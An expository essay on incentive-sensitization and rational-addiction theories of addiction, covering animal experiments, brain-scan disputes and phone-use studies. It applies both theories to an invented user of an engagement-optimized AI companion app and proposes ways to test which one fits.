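Researchers disagree about whether dopamine affects pleasure. Rats lick sugar water in bursts, and longer bursts usually mean that it tastes better. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (2024) cites experiments in which drugs that block dopamine shortened the bursts, just as diluting the sugar does. In reply, *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* argues that a rat must approach a spout and choose to drink before it licks, so licking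 reflects "wanting" as well as "liking". Delivering sugar straight into the mouth avoids this problem.

The reply is reasonable, but the animal evidence still depends heavily on one kind of test, which measures pleasure in tastes. The human evidence helps because drugs that suppress dopamine reduced people's desire for more cocaine or amphetamine without reducing how pleasant they rated those stimulants. People with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells, rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do.

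### How cues gain their pull

A cue can predict a reward without being attractive in itself. Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011) separated prediction from attraction in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, using two lines of rats, one bred for high activity in an unfamiliar place and the other for low activity. A lever appeared for eight seconds, and then food arrived in a tray elsewhere in the cage. Pressing the lever did nothing. Rats from the high-activity line still ran to the lever and handled it, while rats from the other line went to the tray and waited. Researchers call the first group sign-trackers and the second goal-trackers.

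Both groups learned at the same rate, so the lever predicted food equally well for both. But when a nose poke brought the lever back briefly, without food, sign-trackers worked harder for it.

Flagel and colleagues then measured dopamine in the accumbens over six days of training. In sign-trackers, dopamine release increased at the sight of the lever and decreased at the food. In goal-trackers, release at the sight of the lever did not increase, and the response to the food stayed much the same. Each group had only five rats, but the same pattern appeared in ordinary rats not bred for the trait.

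Finally, the researchers gave the rats a dopamine-blocking drug during seven training sessions and tested them without it in an eighth. The sign-trackers had not learned to approach the lever, but the goal-trackers went to the tray as readily as goal-trackers that had never had the drug.

These results matter because many neuroscientists hold that dopamine is a teaching signal that reflects the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. If that were all dopamine did, goal-trackers should have needed it to learn too. However, in a later experiment, reported in *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* (2019), blocking D1 dopamine receptors also stopped rats from learning to goal-track, while blocking D2 receptors impaired only their learning to sign-track. Dopamine probably plays some part in learning what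 predicts what, but the attraction to the cue itself depends on it more. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026) cites experiments in which briefly silencing dopamine cells while the cue was present prevented sign-tracking but not goal-tracking.

Some experiments also suggest that sign-trackers keep approaching the lever after the food has lost its appeal, which would be a clear case of a cue still motivating behavior after the reward stops giving pleasure. But *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* notes that other researchers have contested this finding.

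### Why the pull lasts

Researchers once focused on tolerance, the weakening of a drug's effects with repeated use. In the 1980s they found that some effects grow instead, which is called sensitization. A rat that receives amphetamine repeatedly becomes more active in response to it, and its brain releases more dopamine each time. Sensitization is strongest when the doses are high and spaced apart, as in weekend binges. Rats that take cocaine in short binges with pauses between them become more sensitized, and behave more like addicts, than rats that can take it continuously for six or more hours a day.

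Tolerance and withdrawal usually fade within days or weeks after someone stops taking a drug, but sensitization can last for years, in people as well as rats, and may be permanent. Tolerance and sensitization can develop in the same brain at the same time, and tolerance can temporarily hide sensitization. This may be why craving is often stronger a month after quitting than in the first few days, which a theory based on withdrawal cannot easily explain.

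A sensitized dopamine system overreacts to cues for seconds or minutes at a time, particularly in places where the person used to take the drug, but it is not constantly overactive. Stress strengthens the reaction, and happy excitement, such as from winning the lottery, can too. A person can therefore feel in control for weeks and then have an urge that surprises them.

People can resist these urges, but they have to do it again and again, and a single failure can start a binge. Suppose someone has 300 urges in a year and a 99 percent chance of resisting each one. If each attempt is independent, the chance of resisting them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

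Robinson and Berridge call this a motivational compulsion. An addict still makes choices, and may hold off for a reward or because of a threat, but the "wanting" distorts those choices. Evidence that smokers cut down when prices rise is therefore consistent with the theory, and a response to price alone is not enough to tell a sensitized smoker from a rational one.

Most people who try drugs do not become addicted. Only about 30 percent of people who take cocaine become long-term addicts, and fewer than 4 percent of patients who receive prescription opioids for pain develop problematic use. Genes, sex hormones and earlier stress affect how easily a person becomes sensitized. So does the way they take the drug, since smoking or injecting it gets it to the brain faster. Robinson and Berridge think that many heavy users are not sensitized at all and can stop if they choose, so how much someone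 uses is a poor test of whether the theory applies to them.

### A formula for "wanting"

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned part of the theory into mathematics. They started from a standard model of learning, in which a cue's value is the reward that has followed it in the past, with later rewards counting for less. They then added a factor, κ (kappa), for the present state of the body and brain:

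"wanting" = κ × r + γ × V(next)

Here r is the learned value of the reward that the cue immediately signals, V(next) is the learned value of whatever comes after that, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. When κ is 1, the formula reduces to the standard model. Hunger or sensitization raises κ above 1 for the relevant reward, and a full stomach lowers it below 1.

Suppose a phone buzzes, and its owner sees the name of an AI companion and then reads a message. The owner has learned from experience that the message is worth 10, and γ is 0.8 (both numbers are invented). The buzz brings no immediate reward, so its pull is κ × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8. The name directly signals the message, and no further reward follows, so its pull is κ × 10.

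| State of the user | κ | Pull of the buzz | Pull of the name | Learned value of the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as when learning | 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Has just chatted for hours | 0.5 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Sensitized | 3 | 8 | 30 | 10 |

In the sensitized state, the name on the screen pulls three times as hard as before, even though the user doesn't expect the message to be better and won't enjoy it more. The extra pull comes late, so a user who feels only mild interest at the buzz can find the name very hard to ignore a moment later.

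Zhang and colleagues tested the idea that κ can change "wanting" at once, without new learning. They taught rats that one tone came before a pleasant sugar solution and another came before an unpleasant salt solution, three times as salty as the sea. At first, only the sugar tone made cells in the ventral pallidum fire rapidly. The researchers then used drugs to induce salt deficiency overnight, a state the rats had never experienced. When they played the tones again, the cells fired at least as much for the salt tone as for the sugar tone, although the rats had not tasted salt since becoming deficient.

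If the salt tone started with a negative value, multiplying it by a positive κ cannot explain this result, because the product would still be negative. For such cases Zhang and colleagues add the natural logarithm of κ instead. In their simulation, a cue for something unpleasant has a value of about −1.25 after ten rounds of learning. If κ rises to 5, adding its logarithm, 1.61, brings the value to 0.36, and the animal is drawn to the cue it used to avoid.

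A second experiment tested sensitization directly. Rats learned that one cue led to a second, and the second to sugar. Some then received binge-like doses of amphetamine, followed by a month without it. In these sensitized rats, the cells' firing shifted toward the second cue, the one closer to the sugar, as the formula predicts. A fresh dose of amphetamine had a similar effect, and combining it with sensitization had a larger one. The standard learning model predicts no such shift until the rats have been able to learn that the sugar has become more valuable.

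The experiments support the claim that "wanting" depends on more than learned value. They give less support to the formula, because no one can yet measure κ independently of the behavior or brain activity it is supposed to explain. The choice between multiplying and adding also makes the model easier to fit to results.

Zhang and colleagues observe that the formula has the same form as quasi-hyperbolic discounting, an economic model of people who give extra weight to whatever they can have now, like the smokers whom Gruber and Köszegi described. In economics the extra weight usually applies to all immediate rewards, whereas κ can be different for each kind of reward and can change from one minute to the next. A person could therefore be patient about money and food and still be unable to ignore one app.

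### Compulsions in Parkinson's patients

Some of the best human evidence comes from a side effect of Parkinson's drugs that replace dopamine or stimulate the cells that respond to it. Some patients who take them develop strong urges to gamble, shop, binge on food, use the internet or pursue sex. Berridge and Robinson put the share at about 15 percent in 2016 and at up to 45 percent in their 2024 review. Some patients also take far more of their medication than prescribed and visit several neurologists to get it, though they do not necessarily like it more than other patients do.

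Brain scans link these urges to dopamine. When patients look at pictures related to a compulsion, L-dopa, a drug the brain turns into dopamine, raises dopamine release more in those who have the compulsion than in those who don't. Among patients who overuse L-dopa, those with a larger release report wanting the drug more compulsively but not liking it more.

This is stronger evidence than most comparisons between addicts and other people, because doctors prescribed the drugs for a movement disorder, not because the patients already had these urges. Untreated Parkinson's patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or have behavioral addictions. The compulsions usually fade quickly once patients stop taking the drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors. The cases therefore show that extra dopamine activity can cause excessive "wanting", but they are weaker evidence that the "wanting"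 persists after the cause is gone, which is the part of the theory that explains relapse.

### The dispute over brain scans

The most serious objection to the theory is that many addicted people seem to have too little dopamine activity. PET scans, which track a radioactive substance in the brain, often show that they release less dopamine than other people when they take a drug. They also tend to have fewer D2 receptors, which dopamine acts on. Some prominent researchers, including Nora Volkow and George Koob, have concluded that addicted people have a weakened reward system and find drugs and everything else less rewarding.

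Robinson and Berridge answer that heavy drug use may cause the loss of receptors, since brain cells partly compensate for too much stimulation. Not every study finds this loss, and one found that alcohol released more dopamine in alcoholics than in social drinkers. Even people who respond weakly to the drug often respond unusually strongly to its cues, and the theory says that cues trigger "wanting".

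They also think that sensitization may not show up in a hospital scanner because people do not expect drugs there. Similarly, flight attendants who smoke seldom crave a cigarette in the middle of a long flight, when they cannot have one, but start to near the end. Cocaine produced the kind of dopamine response that the theory predicts when researchers let users prepare the drug with their own equipment, but not in a study without the equipment.

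The reply about cues is the best of these, because it explains how the same person can respond weakly to the drug and strongly to its cues. Most of the cue studies used fMRI, which measures blood oxygen rather than dopamine, but some PET studies also found that cues raise dopamine and that larger rises go with stronger craving. The reply about settings is plausible and testable, but if researchers can attribute every weak response to the wrong room or to testing too soon, no scan will count against the theory. A fair test would be to scan people after long abstinence, in a realistic setting and with familiar cues. If they still showed no heightened response, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

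Opioids are harder to explain through dopamine. Two PET studies of long-term heroin users found that an opioid did not raise dopamine, even though heroin gave users in one study a euphoric high. One of the studies also found no dopamine release when people expected heroin. Critics add that drugs differ too much for one mechanism to explain their appeal. People and rats both prefer heroin at home and cocaine elsewhere. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting')* argues that no theory tracing all drug reward to dopamine can account for this preference.

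In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) reply that the heroin users were taking methadone, another opioid, and were scanned only a day after their last dose, when tolerance could mask sensitization. PET is also insensitive. In one morphine study, the scan signal changed by only 8 or 9 percent, which may reflect roughly a fivefold rise in dopamine. They also say that the preferred settings affect where people use drugs but do not explain why some users become compulsive.

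An insensitive scan can explain why researchers found no dopamine release, but not why addicted people often show less release than other people under the same scan. There is little human evidence on opioids on either side. Still, if heroin can produce euphoria without a rise in dopamine, that supports half of the theory, the claim that dopamine is not what makes drugs pleasant.

### Measuring "wanting" in people

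Researchers can measure a mouse's "wanting" by timing it on a runway, but they cannot measure human "wanting" as directly. The obvious method is to ask people how much they want something and how much they enjoy it. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking stayed high and steady, as the theory predicts. But a person's answer may describe a reasoned desire, "wanting" in Berridge's sense, or both, and the cocaine users with the two buttons show that people can be wrong about what motivates them.

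Researchers therefore also measure whether cues capture attention. Heroin users whose attention was drawn more strongly to pictures of heroin were more likely to relapse in the next three months. Attention is an imperfect sign of "wanting", though, because people also look at what frightens them, and Berridge and Robinson think the same dopamine circuits are involved in some kinds of fear. The most convincing studies would combine several measures, including how hard people work for a reward, and separately record how much they enjoy it at the time.

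The drinkers' steady enjoyment is consistent with the theory, which requires only that "wanting" grows out of proportion to "liking". A person can be sensitized to something and still enjoy it as much as ever. Critics have argued that the theory must be wrong because many addicts still enjoy their drugs. Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame for this common misreading, since a diagram in their 1993 paper showed pleasure falling as "wanting" rose.

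### Gambling and other behavior without a drug

Unlike slot machines and chatbots, addictive drugs act on the dopamine system chemically. In 2016 Berridge and Robinson wrote that sensitization might arise without drugs in some highly susceptible people, through mechanisms that no one yet understood. By 2024 they believed that this happens to some people with behavioral addictions.

Part of the case for incentive sensitization comes from brain scans, which show that compulsive gamblers respond unusually strongly to gambling cues, as do some binge eaters to food and some people in treatment for compulsive pornography use to sexual images. According to *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*, researchers who study gamblers associate "wanting" with the anticipation of a reward and "liking" with the response to the outcome. These associations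 are rough, because a gambler waiting for a result also has expectations about it, which are part of learning rather than "wanting".

Experiments on uncertainty are more informative about how a behavior could have the same effects as a drug. Rats are more attracted to a cue followed by food half the time than to one always followed by food, even though the uncertain cue predicts food less reliably. Exposure to uncertain rewards also makes rats respond more strongly to amphetamine later and take more of it, much as earlier doses of the drug would. Gambling rewards are uncertain, and people with gambling problems release more dopamine than others when they take amphetamine.

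The rat experiments make it plausible that experience alone can produce something like sensitization, but they do not show how often this happens in people or how strong the effect is compared with that of cocaine. Many ordinary activities, such as fishing and looking for a job, also involve uncertain rewards and rarely become compulsive. The scans of gamblers compare people who already have a problem with people who do not, so they cannot show whether gambling sensitized the gamblers or whether they already reacted strongly to rewards before they started. Researchers would have to start measuring people before they took up gambling to find out.

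## What each model predicts about users of engagement-maximizing AI

Nadia, an invented user, moves in January to a city where she knows almost nobody. She downloads an AI companion app in her first week there, and by June she has tried to quit. The developer chooses the companion's replies and the timing of its notifications by testing which ones bring people back.

Parts of her story resemble those of real users. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describes interviews with young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. Over time, they had talked to their companions longer and more often. They stayed partly because the companion was always available, and many felt ashamed of the relationship.

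### Six months with an AI companion

If Nadia is a rational addict, she downloads the app in January because she expects its benefits to exceed its full price. Loneliness makes conversation more valuable to her. Becker and Murphy also allow stressful events to add directly to the habit stock, so she can start with some of a regular user's taste for the companion. They predict that stress she expects later will raise her use now, so if she knows her only friend in the city will leave in March, she has a reason to build up the habit in January.

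Incentive sensitization makes no special prediction about first use. Nadia may download the app out of loneliness or curiosity. At this stage, her "wanting" and "liking" should roughly match, as *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* notes they generally do.

Nadia's use then rises under both models. In the rational addiction model, the farsighted chatbot user from the earlier example talks for 39 minutes on the first day and settles at 50 minutes a day within two weeks. If Nadia is becoming sensitized, her use is more likely to rise in bursts, at the times and places where she usually talks to the companion.

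In April Nadia goes hiking for a week without a phone signal. When she gets home, she sees a notification saying that the companion has missed her. In the worked example, the habit stock halves every night without use, so less than 1 percent remains after seven nights. If she is rational, her tastes are almost those of a newcomer, and she talks for about 39 minutes. The notification doesn't change this because it gives her no new information. If she is sensitized, the week away does little to weaken the pull, and the notification can set off a strong urge even though she doesn't expect the conversation to be any better than usual.

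In May the company announces that it will charge by the minute from June. A rational Nadia cuts down before the charge begins, and Becker and Murphy predict a larger cut the longer she has known about it. But the effect can be small. At the price in the earlier example, a week's notice lowers use on the last free day from 50 minutes to 48.1, barely more than a day's notice does. A researcher would need many users to detect this. Incentive sensitization makes no firm prediction about announcements, because sensitized people also make plans. A sensitized Nadia might resolve to cut down, succeed on quiet evenings and fail when her phone buzzes.

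Suppose a user deletes her AI companion app and vows never to go back. Two weeks later she sees a stranger on a train typing to the same companion, and she reinstalls the app that night. Incentive sensitization would predict this relapse. A rational addict might also go back if quitting was an experiment that turned out badly or if her circumstances had changed.

In *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2002) argue that the rational account of relapse is inadequate. They report that in 2000, 70 percent of American smokers wanted to quit completely and 41 percent stopped for at least a day to try, but only 4.7 percent lasted more than three months. People who intend to quit whatever happens and then start again have failed to carry out their plan, which consistent planners don't do. The argument is sound, but it depends on what smokers mean when they say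 in a survey that they want to quit "completely". Probably few have thought through every circumstance in which they might start again.

### The predictions side by side

| | Rational addiction | Incentive sensitization | What researchers need to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment over time | Falls if the habit is harmful | Stays level or falls | Ratings after conversations, and mood on days without access |
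| Pull over time | Follows the habit stock, so it fades after a break | Grows in susceptible users and can outlast a long break | Money or effort that users will spend to get in |
| Announced future changes | Use changes at the announcement | No firm prediction, but cues can defeat plans | Daily use by people who hear the news at different, randomly chosen times |
| Cues | Matter if they carry news or make using more valuable | Raise the pull without raising expected enjoyment | Responses to randomly timed notifications, with expected and actual enjoyment |
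| Self-imposed limits | Users may pay to avoid cravings, but not simply to lose an option | Users who recognize the problem may pay for strict limits | What users will pay for limits with and without an override |
| Relapse after abstinence | Follows stress, a lower price or another change | Can follow a cue alone, even months later | Months of contact with people who quit, including their use of rival apps |
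| Differences between people | Depend on patience, stress and how the habit affects each person | Depend on susceptibility to sensitization | Patience, stress and responses to cues, starting before first use |
| Information | New facts about harm reduce use, but reminders do not | Facts change intentions more than urges | Intentions and use after new facts, and after reminders of old ones |

In the row on information, smokers' response to news about health risks is consistent with incentive sensitization, because people have reasoned desires as well as urges. Responses to reminders distinguish the two models better. Bernheim and Rangel observe that a recovering addict with a strong craving is less likely to give in, at least for a while, if someone mentions consequences the addict already knows about. A rational addict has already taken those consequences into account, so a reminder should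 change nothing.

### Falling enjoyment fits both models

Reinforcement and tolerance can lead a rational addict to use a companion more each month and enjoy it less, so this pattern alone would not show that Nadia had lost control. In the worked example, the farsighted user's minutes rise by more than a quarter between the first day and the settled routine, while daily utility falls from 1,580 to 750. The user foresaw both changes and still considers the plan the best one available.

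The user keeps using the chatbot because days without it have become worse. For a newcomer, a day without the chatbot has a utility of zero, so the first day's conversation is worth 1,580. For someone with a habit stock of 50, a day without it has a utility of −1,500 and a day with it has a utility of 750, so the conversation is worth 2,250.

Bernheim and Rangel argue that the rational model can't account for this pattern, because it assumes that past use makes each further dose more valuable, yet many addicts keep using a drug as the high weakens. Their objection overlooks cases like the worked example, in which the value of using rises because not using has become so unpleasant. The objection is stronger when people hardly suffer without the product. Suppose Nadia enjoyed the companion less than before, barely missed it on her hiking trip, and used it more than ever when she got home. That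 would be hard to explain with Becker and Murphy's model but not with Robinson and Berridge's. Researchers can't tell the two cases apart from her ratings of conversations alone. They also need to know how she feels on days without access.

### Rational users who respond to cues

Nadia's reaction to the notification in April seems to favor incentive sensitization, but economists have also modeled such reactions as rational. *A Cue-Theory of Consumption* (Laibson, 2001) draws on experiments in which people or animals repeatedly encountered a cue paired with something they consumed. Eventually the cue alone raised the marginal utility of consuming it, or the value of one more unit. Laibson built this effect into a model in which a person always chooses rationally, even though their preferences can change from moment to moment and their impatience can spike when a cue appears.

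In the worked example, reinforcement adds 0.2 × 50 = 10 to the value of each minute for a settled user. Suppose this happens only when the phone has just buzzed, and each minute causes later harm worth 20 either way. The user stops when the value of one more minute falls to 20, which takes 50 minutes after a buzz (60 + 10 − 50 = 20) and 40 minutes on an evening without one (60 − 40 = 20).

A strong response to notifications is therefore compatible with rational addiction. Muting them is too, since people in Laibson's model will give something up to manage their cues. Both theories can also explain evidence that addicts relapse less when they leave familiar surroundings, so that evidence does not distinguish between them. For example, Bernheim and Rangel cite the low relapse rate among heroin users who came home from Vietnam, and suggest that the veterans met fewer reminders of the drug than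 other young addicts did.

The theories differ on whether a cue makes using the AI more worthwhile. In Laibson's theory, a conversation after a buzz is worth more to Nadia than one without it. Under incentive sensitization, the buzz can make her try harder to reach the companion even though she gains no more from talking to it.

Researchers could test this by randomly choosing which evenings to send Nadia a notification and, separately, which evenings to block the app, so that only some blocked evenings include a notification. They would then measure how hard she tries to get in and how she feels later. If a notification makes her try much harder but makes the block only slightly more unpleasant, that would be evidence for incentive sensitization. The comparison would not be exact, because an unsatisfied urge is itself unpleasant and researchers would have to put effort and mood on a common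 scale, such as money.

### Whether users foresee the habit

The basic rational addiction model predicts that users know how their use is likely to develop. Researchers could test this by asking users in January to predict their daily minutes in March and paying them for accuracy. One user's wrong guess would mean little, because she might have had an unusually lonely month. If most users guessed too low, that would count against the basic model, though users who could not have known how habit-forming the product was might still be rational in the sense Orphanides and Zervos described.

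Projection bias, the failure to allow for how today's use will change tomorrow's tastes, would also make people underestimate their future use, so low guesses would not prove sensitization. If sensitization is the cause, the largest errors should come on days with strong cues, because people make their predictions in calmer moments.

Researchers can test whether people look ahead by observing how they respond to announced price changes. In *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, Gruber and Köszegi studied cigarette taxes that American states had passed but not yet imposed. Only 8 of 160 tax changes between 1973 and 1996 had passed as much as a year in advance, so earlier tests that used next year's prices had assumed that smokers could predict what legislators would do. To rule out stockpiling, they measured how much people smoked, not just sales, and found that smoking fell after the announcements.

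Chatbots avoid the problem of stockpiling because users can't store up conversations. But a higher monthly subscription fee is a poor test of rational addiction because it doesn't make an extra minute more expensive. A rational user has a reason to talk less before the increase only if they plan to cancel.

If users responded to an announcement, that would show foresight but wouldn't rule out sensitization. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, people are sometimes in a "cold" state, in which they weigh all the consequences, and sometimes in a "hot" state, triggered by cues, in which they use the drug whatever their preferences. In the cold state, they know that using now makes the hot state more likely later. They can therefore cut down ahead of a price rise and still lose control when a cue appears.

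### Whether the pull exceeds the expected benefit

To find out whether Nadia "wants" the companion more than she expects to benefit from it, researchers could ask her before a conversation how much she expects to enjoy it, measure how much tedious work she will do to get in, and ask afterward how much she enjoyed it. Under incentive sensitization, the work she is willing to do should grow over the months without a matching rise in expected or actual enjoyment. She may also use the companion to calm down or to avoid feeling worse, so the questions have to cover those benefits too.

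Kirk and colleagues tried to measure "liking" and "wanting" separately for chatbots. To assess "liking", they asked participants after each conversation to rate how engaging and likeable the model was. To assess "wanting", they asked every week how sad participants felt when conversations ended, later asked whether they intended to seek AI companionship, and at the end let them spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. The ratings are a reasonable measure of "liking", but the measures of "wanting" are less convincing. A person can be sad to lose something they value on reflection, and some people say goodbye out of politeness. The amount of use is also weak evidence of "wanting", because the study asked people to talk to the model every weekday.

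Researchers could also interrupt Nadia and ask whether using the companion right now is a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel argue that none of the earlier economic theories can explain why addicts sometimes say yes, since in those theories people always do what seems best to them at the time. But many companion users feel ashamed, which makes the answer hard to interpret. Nadia might call the conversation a mistake out of embarrassment, even if she would not choose to do anything else.

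### Whether users would pay for restraint

Suppose Nadia talks to the companion on 12 evenings a month. On 10 of them she follows an urge and, by her own calm judgment, ends up $3 worse off. The other two evenings are worth $6 each to her. Software that locked her out all month would save her $30 but take away $12 of benefit, so she should be willing to pay up to $18 for it. If she were a rational addict, every evening would be worth at least as much to her as everything she gave up for it, now and later, so the lock would either have no value to her or make her worse off.

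Rational addicts might still pay to avoid cravings, for example by checking into a clinic to get away from cues. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that they should then prefer a clinic that keeps the drug on hand in case a craving comes anyway. Many real addicts choose a clinic because they expect cravings and want help resisting them.

The equivalent test would offer Nadia two locks, one she can override at any time and one she cannot. Paying more for the strict lock would be good evidence against the basic rational model. It would be weaker evidence against a rational model with cues, because a strict lock might prevent cravings, as a long flight seems to do for flight attendants who smoke. To check this, researchers would have to ask her about cravings while the lock was on.

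Paying for the strict lock would not prove that Nadia was sensitized, because the present-focused smokers in Gruber and Köszegi's model also want to limit their later choices. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could check whether she is just as impatient about money. Refusing the lock would not show that she was rational, since people who don't foresee their lapses have no reason to buy one.

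### Why usage logs are not enough

The company's logs would record every minute Nadia spent in the app, but the company could not use them to tell these explanations apart. Suppose she opened the app three minutes after the notification in April. The notification may have made a conversation more worthwhile, or it may have triggered an urge she would rather not have had. She may also have been about to open the app anyway, particularly if the developer's system sends notifications when it expects people to return.

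The company could find out on its own whether a notification brought a user back by randomizing when it sends notifications. To find out whether coming back was good for her, it would also need to know what she had expected from the conversation, how she felt afterward, and how her evening would have gone without it. If she deletes one AI companion and moves to a competitor's, she will also look abstinent in the first company's logs.

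Averages can mislead even when researchers collect all of this. Suppose that over six months the pull of the app rises by 20 points in the fifth of users who are susceptible and falls by 5 points in everyone else. The average change is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 5 = 0, which hides the sensitization in the susceptible users. Kirk and colleagues guarded against this by tracking "wanting" and "liking" separately for each participant. To learn why some people are more susceptible, researchers would also have to measure their patience, stress and responses to cues before they first opened the app.

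## Whether users foresee their habits and keep to their plans

Economists have run two of the tests proposed for Nadia on real phone users. They told people three weeks ahead that they would be rewarded for lower use, to see whether they would prepare for it, and they offered people a way to limit their own screen time, to see whether they would use it. The results suggest that people know their habits fairly well but rarely act on that knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the strict rational model and fits better with a position economists had already developed for smokers.

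### Looking ahead and still breaking a plan

Becker and Murphy assumed that people take the future into account. They also assumed that people are time-consistent, meaning that when the future arrives they still want to do what they had planned. Gruber and Köszegi kept the first assumption and replaced the second with present bias, an extra preference for whatever happens now over everything that happens later. In their version, a person choosing at time t maximizes

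U(t) + β × [δU(t+1) + δ²U(t+2) + …]

Here δ is the ordinary discount factor between one period and the next. The second factor, β, reduces the weight on all future periods relative to the present. When β is 1, the person is Becker and Murphy's consistent planner. Most of the psychological evidence that Gruber and Köszegi cite puts β between one half and 1.

Suppose an hour with an AI companion tonight gives a user 10 units of benefit but causes 12 units of harm tomorrow through lost sleep. Let β be 0.7, and ignore δ. A day earlier, both the benefit and the harm are in the future, so the user discounts them to 7 and 8.4 and plans to skip the conversation. When the evening comes, the benefit counts as the full 10 and the harm still counts as 8.4, so the user talks after all.

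Suppose the company announces that it will start charging tomorrow. A stronger habit will then be more expensive, which raises the later cost of tonight's hour to 15. The user compares 10 with 10.5 and stays off the app. They respond to a future price as a rational addict would, although on ordinary nights they break their own plan.

Some present-biased people, whom economists call sophisticated, know they will give in. They may want a commitment device, a limit they place on their own later choices. In one study that Gruber and Köszegi describe, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. Naive people expect to keep to their plans. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56 percent said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31 percent had quit by then. Of those who smoked more than a pack a day, those who expected to quit were about as likely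 to be smoking five years later (74 percent) as those who expected to continue (72 percent).

Projection bias, or choosing as if today's tastes will last, is a different mistake. An example is buying a convertible because today is sunny. Even a person with perfect self-control can make this mistake and form too strong a habit, like the chatbot user who settled at 75 minutes a day instead of 50.

### Paying people to use their phones less

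In 2020 Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment that could measure habit, present bias, projection bias and naivety in the same people. The 1,933 adults from their survey installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day. They call this social media use, though browsers accounted for 44 of those minutes.

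They randomly offered a quarter of the participants a bonus of $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. That works out at $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. Separately, they gave a random 60 percent of participants a feature for setting daily time limits on their own apps.

The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. People who had received it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. They had nothing more to earn by then, so the lasting reduction is good evidence of a habit in the economic sense, but it doesn't show what the habit consists of. Allcott and colleagues mention that people might, for example, have let online friendships lapse or lost the routine of responding to certain cues.

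An experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, suggests that habits depend on more than minutes of past use. In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid some people to stop using Douyin for four weeks and others to turn off its personalized recommendations. The people who stopped showed no significant change in use afterward, while those who had turned off personalization used the app less. If a habit depended only on past minutes of use, stopping completely should have had the larger effect. The group without personalization also came to view Douyin more negatively, so they may have changed their minds about the app instead of losing a habit.

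### Three weeks' notice

Allcott and colleagues told people about the bonus three weeks before it began. A rational addict would have started cutting down right away, as with an announced price rise. The researchers estimate that using the apps for one minute a day less in one three-week period lowers use by about 0.34 minutes a day in the next. Cutting an hour a day during the notice period would therefore have lowered use by about 20 minutes a day during the bonus period, which was worth about $17 in bonus payments.

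With full foresight, the average participant should have cut use by 16 minutes a day during the notice period. The reduction was 5 minutes, barely distinguishable from zero, and most of it came in the first half of the period, although people preparing for the bonus should have cut back more as it got closer. The early reduction may have come from a survey that had just drawn attention to the bonus, or from chance, since the bonus group was already using the apps slightly less before the announcement. Allcott and colleagues therefore rely on the second half, when the reduction was 2 minutes a day, or 12 percent of the reduction expected with full foresight.

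The participants understood that their habits would change. In a survey, they predicted that the bonus would reduce their use by 52 minutes a day, close to the actual 56. They also predicted that part of the reduction would outlast the payments, and if anything they overestimated how much. Yet they hardly allowed for their habits when deciding whether to open an app.

The researchers treat this as projection bias and measure it with α, the weight people put on their tastes staying as they are, which runs from 0 (full foresight) to 1 (none). Their estimate is 0.90, with a confidence interval from 0.58 to 1, so the data rule out full foresight but are consistent with people foreseeing up to about two-fifths of the habit. Murphy had put smokers at 0.7 or 0.75 on a scale where 1 is fully rational. These phone users score about 0.1 on a similar scale, and the evidence is better than Murphy's because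 the researchers chose at random who would face the future price.

Present bias could explain part of the shortfall, since it also shrinks the reward for preparing. But a β of 0.7 would reduce the response by only about a third, far less than the nine-tenths observed. The instructions may also have discouraged some people from starting early, because three text messages reminded the bonus group that there was "no bonus for changing your screen time before then". The researchers sent these reminders to prevent confusion about dates.

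### Limits that people set for themselves

The limits tested whether people wanted help keeping to their plans. Participants could set a daily limit for any app on their phone, and changes took effect the next day, so nobody could loosen a limit immediately. The app closed when time ran out. Random assignment determined whether a participant could then ask for more time immediately, after a delay of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all.

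Participants earned nothing by setting limits, but 89 percent of those who had the feature set limits that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78 percent still had such limits in the last three weeks of the study. Use of the six apps fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. The limits were strict enough to cut phone use by 53 minutes a day, but people often gave themselves extra time. About half of the time they saved went to other apps on the same phone.

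The researchers also asked people to choose between keeping the limits for another three weeks and receiving various sums of money, and told them that a few participants would get what they chose. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits. About 58 percent were willing to give up something, and a fifth would give up more than $10. An addict in Becker and Murphy's basic model would pay nothing for the limits.

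Paying for a limit does not prove present bias, however. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, points out that people may want to remove a temptation even if they expect to resist it, because resisting takes effort. In Toussaert's experiment, the temptation was to read a story during a tedious task. But people who would have resisted anyway have no reason to use their phones less once they have a limit. Use fell by 22 minutes, so for many participants the limit must have done more than save them the effort of resisting.

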